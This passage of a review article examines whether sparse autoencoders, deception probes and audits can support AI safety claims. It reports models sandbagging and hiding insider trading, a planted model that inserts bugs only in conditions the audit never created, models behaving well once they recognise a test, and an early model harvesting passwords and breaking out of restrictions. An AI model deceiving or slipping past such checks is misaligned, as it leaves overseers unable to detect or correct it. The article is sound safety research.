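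*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic synthetic data. Its 16,384 features include correlated ones and hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only with its more general parent. Matryoshka SAEs recovered these features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly. They choose one latent at a time, subtract its contribution, and look for the latent that best fits the remainder. When the features were packed into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. They seem to have used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the remainder, so a rise in explained variance can be a sign of worse feature recovery.

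Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings about SAEs come from reading single directions where concepts are curved. That can't explain the failures on synthetic data, because every feature in these tests is a direction. Ordinary probes trained on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's activations reached an average F1 of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, so the activations did contain the information. But in a real model, SAEs could fail both because concepts are curved and for whatever reason they fail on synthetic data.

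Synthetic rankings also depend on details. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last and TopK first. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested plain TopK, and the two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery.

### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, where nobody knows the right answer, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that could learn only in part. They used three baselines:

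- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors stay at random values and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the dictionary.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each dictionary vector can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160:

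| SAE | Explained variance | Probing (k = 1) | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, quoting scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Each comparison uses the best baseline for that score, which is the strictly frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for the other two.

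The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a dictionary vector to become

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting vector and u is any direction perpendicular to it. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every feature direction is almost perpendicular to r, so training can give d a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with whichever feature it likes. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting vector. That rules out a close match, but not a rough one.

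The editing score fell as the vectors had less freedom to move, from 0.73 at a minimum similarity of 0.8 to 0.71 at 0.9, 0.68 at 0.95, and about 0.56 when they couldn't move at all. The soft-frozen result shows that the editing score can't distinguish a dictionary that is free to match the model's features closely from one that can match them only roughly. Given the drop when the vectors were fixed, it doesn't show that random directions are good enough for editing.

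Freezing the dictionary is also a weak test of probing and automated interpretability, because both depend on when a latent is active and neither uses its dictionary vector. The frozen encoder is a fairer control. Its probing accuracy of 0.64 is nearly two thirds of the way from guessing (0.50) to the trained SAE, probably because, for almost any concept, some of the 73,728 random latents will correlate with it. Automated interpretability separated the frozen encoder from the trained SAE better. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

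The editing score's scale is misleading. The score averages how well an edit changes the chosen fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit with no effect scores 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49–0.51, which probably means none of them could edit anything. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485. Layer 12 is more informative, and the strictly frozen versions did clearly worse than the trained SAE there.

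"Match" is therefore too strong a word. The trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20, with only three training runs of each. But the gaps are small, so a good score is only weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not carry over to these comparisons. Its partly frozen versions came about as close to its trained version as the other designs' did to theirs.

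### SAEs on random networks

Researchers can randomise the model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The latents from the random copies often had interpretability scores close to those from the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance.

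The control suggests where the high scores come from. A random transformer still receives a consistent vector for each word, and most words are absent from most texts. If the input is a sparse sum, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which has the same sparse code z and a different dictionary, WD. The random network passes on structure that was already in the text, and the SAE finds it. In toy experiments, random MLPs even made their inputs look sparser, so the network may add some apparent structure of its own. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

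This is a serious objection to treating a random network as an empty baseline. When an SAE finds a latent for "dog" in a random transformer, the latent reflects structure that is really there, but it would be a mistake to conclude from its high score that training produced it.

One simple measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues computed how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those latents represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, latents in later layers still activated on only one or a few tokens. Automated interpretability scores don't reflect this difference because a latent for a single word is very easy to describe.

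Neither group thinks its results refute SAEs. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained transformers, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs. A score that is high whether or not a method works isn't evidence for or against the method.

### Dead salmon and null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares these results to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

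The paper gives a similar example with BERT, a language model, whose weights had been set at random. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because a random network can preserve information about which words a review contains, but it would be wrong to say that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

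The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. Suppose a team's truth probe scores 94%. The team trains the same kind of probe on B copies of the network with random weights and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least 94%) / (B + 1)

If none of the 20 copies reaches 94%, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The team should also report how close the copies came, because 94% means much less if they averaged 90%.

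A team can test other explanations by randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels, rotating the activations, or using a checkpoint from early in training. Most of these null models take little compute, even for a large model.

But beating a null model is a weak test of an explanation, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. It rules out only one alternative, and several incompatible explanations could beat the same null, as the many circuits for XOR probably would. Nonlinear alignment maps can instead make the null hard to beat, because they can fit an algorithm to a random network so well that a trained network has little room to score higher.

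### Knockoffs

If none of the latents in an SAE with 32,768 latents had anything to do with sentiment, about 1,600 would still correlate with it by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for these false positives with knockoffs, a statistical method that pairs every latent with a fake one.

A knockoff has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents as the original, but it carries no extra information about the label. Enkhbayar fits one classifier to the latents and their knockoffs together and computes, for each latent j,

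Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|

For a useless latent, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones are at or above t. The method keeps every latent with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the share of false discoveries the researcher will tolerate on average. With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar kept 129 of 512 latents from Pythia 70M as relevant to the sentiment of film reviews.

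The guarantee assumes that the knockoffs copy the joint distribution of the latents, but Enkhbayar generates them from a Gaussian, and SAE latents are often exactly zero. The test also covered only the 512 most active latents, so it would miss rare ones. Enkhbayar describes the rejected 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent for French text could fail a test for sentiment and still match a feature of the model. A selected latent could also mix sentiment with something else. Knockoffs limit how often chance produces a link to one label, but they don't test whether the SAE's assumptions are true.

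### Checking the scores themselves

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested several SAEBench scores on SAEs trained on synthetic activations. Sparse probing did reasonably well, because SAEs that matched the true features more closely tended to score higher. But the score stopped distinguishing between good SAEs long before they were perfect. With k = 16, nearly all of them identified single features with over 99% accuracy, while their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

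Another score, spurious correlation removal, measures whether deleting a few latents can rid a classifier of a bias, such as using gender to predict profession. At its usual setting, a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL with a perfect dictionary, because synthetic features have no meaning that can be put into words. For those two scores, comparisons with random SAEs and random networks are the best evidence available.

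A stricter test of causal effects comes from Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of an image model from different random weights and matched their latents by direction. Removing a latent's contribution changes the model's output by some amount δ, and removing its match changes it by δ′. Summing over images, the pair passes if

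Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random dictionary vectors.

The 0% is unsurprising, because among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given latent typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with it. Removing that direction could hardly have the same effect as removing the latent. The wide range among trained SAEs is more useful, because it shows how often a researcher's edit depends on which training run produced the SAE. But a pair can pass even when both latents are wrong, for instance if feature absorption has left the same gap in each.

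## What happens to a safety claim when an assumption fails?

How much a false assumption matters depends on what a team wants to claim. Suppose an SAE has latents for only half of a model's features. If one of those latents tracks deception, a team can correctly report that, whatever else the SAE missed. But a team that searches the same latents, finds nothing alarming and reports that the model is safe could be badly wrong.

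### Three kinds of claim

Most safety claims based on a model's internals resemble one of these:

- "We found a deception feature." One direction or latent has to be what the team says it is.
- "Steering removes the deception." Changing the activations has to stop the behaviour on the inputs the team cares about.
- "We looked and found nothing dangerous." The tool has to be able to detect every dangerous thing the model might contain.

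The table sets these claims against the six assumptions, and its last column is for a team that relies on an SAE. The entries are inferences from how the tools work.

| Assumption | A deception feature exists | Steering removes deception | Nothing dangerous was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | For this concept | For this concept | For every dangerous concept |
| Superposition | Not needed | Not needed | The dictionary needs room for every relevant feature |
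| Sparsity | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, since SAEs tend to miss dense or spread-out features |
| Basis alignment | Needed if the evidence is a single latent | Not needed | Needed |
| Temporal consistency | For the texts the claim covers | Needed for untested texts | Needed everywhere |
| Locality | Not needed | No other route may take over | The layer studied must contain every relevant feature |

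Other researchers can check a deception feature without trusting the SAE that suggested it. They can test whether the feature separates new lies from new honest answers. They can also try it on fiction, poker and sales talk, in case it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. If the label is wrong, these tests have a good chance of showing that.

A steering result shows how the vector affects the model on the prompts the team tested. To expect the same result in deployment, the team also has to assume that the vector works in other conversations and that self-repair won't restore the behaviour that steering suppressed.

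A claim that something is absent from a model is much harder to check than a claim that it is present, because refuting it requires an example of what the tool missed. Even a complete list of features might not settle the question. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, notes that deciding whether some reasoning counts as misaligned may be difficult even with perfect interpretability.

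### How much a silent detector is worth

An invented example shows how differently a weak tool affects these claims. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and a detector raises a false alarm on 5% of honest models. Let r be the share of deceptive models it catches. If the detector stays silent, Bayes' rule gives

P(deceptive | silent) = 0.1(1 − r) / [0.1(1 − r) + 0.9 × 0.95]

The same rule gives the probability after an alarm:

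| Share of deceptive models caught | Probability of deception after silence | Probability of deception after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |

If r is 90%, getting no alarm cuts the probability of deception from 10% to 1.2%. If r is 30%, getting no alarm cuts it only to 7.6%, so the team has learned almost nothing. An alarm from the weaker detector is still informative, since it raises the probability from 10% to 40%.

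A team rarely knows r, the fraction of deceptive models its detector catches. Suppose it thinks the detector catches 90% of them if a certain assumption is true and 30% if it is false, and considers both equally likely. The average is 60%, so a model the detector doesn't flag has a 4.5% probability of being deceptive, nearly four times what the team would report if it simply assumed the assumption was true.

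Researchers usually estimate r by running the detector on known cases of deception. This works only if the unknown cases resemble the known ones.

### Lie detectors and new kinds of lie

Researchers have tested linear probes for deception extensively on this point. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known recipe, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The researchers give a model the same factual statement under two instructions, to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, and train a probe to tell which instruction it received. Because the statement is identical, the probe can't rely on its wording. In the original tests, the probe reached an AUC above 0.96 on scenarios such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and concealing insider trading.

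Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same prompts on Gemma 2 9B and tried it on ten datasets. Its AUC was 0.984 on a game in which the model is told to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging, which is close to guessing. On one set of questions, where a role puts the model under pressure to deny facts it knows, the AUC was 0.374. The probe did worse than chance there because it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. (The change of model may account for some of the difference from the original results.)

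In one example, the model had to play a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe classifies departures from what the role calls for as deceptive, even when the model departs from it by telling the truth. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

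They then trained separate probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. The best single probe had an average AUC of 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the original probe. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is inflated because they chose the probes after seeing the scores. In a fairer test on artificial datasets for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases.

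They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. That seems sensible for a company that knows what its chatbot might hide, but it doesn't help a team that wants its safety claim to cover kinds of deception nobody has thought of.

### Which assumption the probes get wrong

It would be easy to blame linearity for these failures, but the evidence mostly points elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. For comparison, they trained probes on each new dataset, allowing them to use only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most:

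| Dataset | AUC of the role-play probe | AUC of a probe trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (Report) | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading (Confirm) | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

In every dataset, a linear readout could separate most deceptive answers from honest ones. The role-play probe had learned a different direction that worked for role-play but transferred poorly.

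The role-play data also contained the information the probe needed for other datasets. Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from a new dataset to choose a handful of the 100 directions, then fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. With 8 to 15 directions, the AUC rose to 0.929 on the Report dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. The probe had difficulty because many directions separated honest from deceptive role-play, and nothing in the training data showed which of them would also work on other datasets.

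The assumption that fails here is temporal consistency in the broad sense, that a direction means the same thing wherever the team uses it. The weak form of linearity still holds, at least within each of these datasets. Switching to a nonlinear probe could make the problem worse, because a more flexible classifier has more ways to fit the training data.

### A lie and an honest answer with the same words

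*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case using Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. In its most difficult dataset, the models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that they know it. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which reads layer 20, had an AUC of 0.12 on these lies.

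A probe trained in the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well, but it flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. A probe can have a good AUC even when its threshold is useless, as also happened when Tsatsos moved probes between models.

Even a good ranking can mislead. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, while many of its honest answers were not. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUC of 0.916 without using activations. To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues selected the replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were true.

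The first directions tested came from role-play, and were calculated as the average activation for deceptive characters minus the average for honest ones. On the identical replies from Llama and Qwen, the main role-play directions did no better than random directions could. They had mostly been detecting how a reply was worded.

The researchers derived a second direction by comparing questions that the model can answer with questions that nobody can, such as those about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply to every question, so the replies were the same in both groups. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth.

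The direction could still reflect something other than knowledge, because the questions in the two groups differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. A second set of more closely matched questions reduced this to 86%, and the direction built from them met all 11 criteria fixed in advance. This is decent evidence that the activations contained information about the model's knowledge, which nobody could have found by reading only the identical replies.

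A detector must meet a stricter requirement to be useful. When Al Zami and colleagues set each cutoff to flag 1% of the honest answers in a dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If 10% of answers were lies (another invented figure) and a detector caught exactly 47% of them while flagging 1% of honest answers, 84% of the answers it flagged would be lies, as would 5.6% of the answers it passed.

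These detection rates may also overstate how well detectors catch a model that denies something it believes. Al Zami and colleagues describe work by Cooney and colleagues (2026), who found that models fine-tuned to lie often don't hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. Detectors based on activations did much worse on models that had passed a check for holding that belief, while a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well. In a lie-detection competition with ten held-out datasets, the winning entry among those with access to the models' internals used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. The main detector from *The Geometry of Lies* would have finished 16th of 30.

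### Harmful intent and the cost of an SAE

A detector that uses SAEs relies on more assumptions than a linear probe does, and in at least one prominent case SAEs underperformed a simple baseline. Google DeepMind found this when it tested whether they could help detect harmful intent in users' messages. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving this line of research lower priority, as Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recount in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

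They suggest that SAEs may struggle because some concepts are spread too widely across the network, or because the model's operations don't use a neat set of human concepts. The second explanation is stronger than this result requires. Tsatsos's probes ranked unsafe requests above safe ones fairly well in several other models, so harmful intent is often readable along one direction even if an SAE has no good latent for it.

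An SAE can lose that information through feature absorption or by dropping weak signals spread over many directions. A probe on the raw activations avoids both problems.

The result matters most for teams that would treat an inactive latent as evidence that a request is harmless, because they would be using a tool that requires more resources and misses more harmful requests. It matters less for a team that uses an SAE only to suggest which harmful requests are missing from its training examples.

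### Audits in which somebody knows the answer

Researchers can measure how much an investigation misses by training a model to have a dangerous trait and asking investigators who don't know the trait to look for it. Such a model is called a model organism. Anthropic describes several of these exercises in its risk update.

The earliest exercise, which led to the hidden-objectives paper by Marks and colleagues (2025), used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a subtle flaw. Human investigators identified the concerning behaviour and traced its cause. This was the only major exercise in which Anthropic worked extensively to make the flaw hard to discover. An imperfect tool can be valuable in such a search because investigators need only one good lead, which they can then confirm by other means.

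Later exercises relied more on automated auditing, in which another model questions the suspect:

- An automated auditor identified 7 out of 10 quirks that system prompts had given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- In four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that had become misaligned through realistic training, automated audits found worse behaviour than in ordinary versions. A brief human review found seriously deceptive behaviour in all four, though it also found milder problems in the ordinary versions.
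- A person working with an automated auditor picked out all three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had trained to undermine it, and didn't flag two harmless ones.

This record is encouraging but small. Excluding the ten quirks, investigators succeeded on all eight models with planted traits. A method that catches 69% of such models would catch all eight about one time in twenty, because 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. In the invented example, a 69% catch rate leaves a 3.5% probability that the model is deceptive after the method finds nothing. Treating the eight as a fair sample is also generous, because the exercises used different methods and the researchers chose the traits.

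The audit failed in the most recent exercise. Anthropic had trained a model to introduce bugs into code, but only after the model had been used across several contexts with the same external memory file. The audit never created that situation, so the model behaved well during the audit. Separate monitoring tools detected the harmful behaviour when it occurred.

This failure shows that an audit also depends on its inputs activating the relevant features, a condition that isn't among the six assumptions. A feature that never becomes active during an audit can't show up in a probe's reading or an SAE's code, however well the tool matches the model. To claim that a model contains nothing dangerous, a team therefore needs a tool that could read every relevant feature and inputs that would activate each one. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits are better at finding misalignment that appears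 in many situations than misalignment confined to rare ones.

### What companies do with internal evidence

AI companies now publish some internal evidence when they release a model, and they use it in quite different ways.

Some of the evidence about Claude Mythos Preview concerned incidents that people had already noticed. Early versions of the model had searched running processes for passwords and broken out of restrictions while trying to complete a task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these incidents. Anthropic found these features using dictionary learning and models that describe activations in words.

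This claim is about features the dictionary contains, so gaps elsewhere in the dictionary don't weaken it. The labels could still be misleading. A "concealment" latent might activate because the model is reading about stolen passwords, whether or not the model intends to conceal anything. Comparing these episodes with authorised security work that uses similar commands would help show whether the subject or an intent to conceal activated the latent.

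A model that can recognise a test might behave well only because it knows that someone is watching. Anthropic used steering to investigate this in Mythos Preview. It suppressed vectors that represent awareness of being evaluated, then reran its behavioural tests. The model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

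The small changes are reassuring if the suppression worked, but a model that still recognised the test in some other way would also have kept behaving well. The vectors might capture only the most obvious kind of test awareness, such as noticing an artificial prompt. Suppressing one direction may also leave others intact, since Braun and colleagues found that quite different vectors can steer the same behaviour. Later components could also compensate for what the researchers removed.

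Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal misalignment that appears only in realistic situations. Hua and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the technique in general, but nobody has shown that their results apply to Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also didn't use the technique in its most realistic audits. In this part of the report, it doesn't discuss whether the vectors capture all of the model's awareness or whether other components compensate.

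These gaps weaken Anthropic's conclusion only to a limited extent because steering isn't the main evidence for it. The conclusion is based mostly on monitoring the model's real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. Steering matters more for extreme situations that don't arise in everyday work. Anthropic treats it as "some evidence" about those situations, which seems about right, although the strength of that evidence depends on how often steering succeeds, which nobody has measured.

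Internal evidence also plays a modest part in other reports. A risk report from Anthropic has a section called "Exploratory interpretability investigations", alongside sections on model organisms and sabotage tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups the company's methods into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. A company could do all three without reading any activations, though auditors could also use internal tools.

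Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't noticed is very unlikely. This claim depends on how much misalignment the company's methods would miss. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, the behavioural tests catch less than it thinks, and the argument has to rely more on internal evidence or on monitoring of real use.

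The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. This let them judge the argument, but they couldn't repeat an experiment on the model's activations or check whether a vector meant what Anthropic thought it did. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions.)

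Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. A conclusion based on limited capabilities still holds if any assumption about features or circuits fails, but that reasoning will stop working as models become more capable.

### Is interpretability worth the effort?

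Hendrycks and Hiscott think that much of the research in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model in terms of its neurons and circuits, should receive fewer resources. They compare neural networks to weather systems and brains, which scientists study through large-scale patterns, and point out that nobody forecasts the weather by following individual molecules. They see little support for the assumption that AI reasoning consists of steps people can grasp.

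They also argue that a short explanation of a model must leave out most of the exceptions, which are often where systems become dangerous. A modern model's weights can take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fit into a kilobyte. If a description that short captured the model's behaviour, a far smaller model should have been enough.

This is a strong argument against certifying a whole model as safe on the basis of a readable summary, but a much weaker one against narrower claims. For example, whether a model encodes the answer to a particular question is a yes-or-no matter. A detector can be useful here without explaining the rest of the model, because the description only has to preserve the distinction the team cares about.

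Their historical case is that the field keeps producing exciting findings that don't last. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset and found that it responded to other kinds of sentence. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Both examples fit the evidence that a component's meaning can change with the input and that the circuits researchers identify are incomplete.

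Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor and control a model. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that individual parts reveal less than how those parts are organised. Self-repair, in which a model compensates for a missing part, supports this warning. But it can also interfere with representation engineering, since a model may compensate for a change to one of these patterns too.

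Representation engineering also faces the problem of changing meanings. Many lie detectors use the honest and deceptive instructions from the paper that introduced the method, and the probe that scored 0.12 on denials of dangerous knowledge was trained on pairs of this kind. Representation engineering looks at larger patterns, so it doesn't need neurons or latents to have neat labels, but the team still has to show that its direction means the same thing on new inputs.

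Defenders of interpretability often expect less of it than its critics think. Barez and colleagues want researchers to combine it with behavioural tests, and they warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence. They distinguish an ambitious programme, which aims to understand a model completely, from a pragmatic one, in which researchers judge methods by whether they help with a specific safety task. The most common failures of assumptions damage the ambitious programme much more than the pragmatic one.

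The case for using several methods depends on whether they miss the same things. In another invented example, a behavioural audit catches 70% of deceptive models and an internal detector catches 30%, each with 5% false alarms. With the same 10% prior, a model that passes the audit has a 3.4% probability of being deceptive. If the two methods fail independently, a model that passes both has a 2.5% probability. If the detector catches only models that the audit would also catch, the probability is 3.6%, so adding the detector gives no extra assurance.

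The identical denials of knowledge are a good reason to add internal methods, which can reveal a difference that is missing from the text. In Liars' Bench, a language model that judged transcripts was the strongest detector overall but couldn't detect these lies, while a direction based on what the tested model knows could detect them in some models. For the planted model with the memory file, adding an internal method to the same audit would probably not have helped, because neither the behaviour nor the activations behind it would have appeared.

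Interpretability can also be useful without serving as a detector. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each of the 100 directions in their role-play data and rate how likely each was to represent deception in general. They kept 19 and trained a probe on those, using no examples from the new datasets. The AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the Report dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The descriptions could be incomplete or partly wrong because the team could measure whether the new probe worked better.

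Researchers can measure how well a tool performs on tasks with known answers, such as detecting labelled lies or planted flaws. A pragmatic programme can use those results to choose between a probe, an SAE and simply reading the transcript. But researchers can't measure performance on a form of deception that nobody has an example of, so a team that reports finding nothing still has to rely on its assumptions about the model to argue that its tools would have detected such deception.
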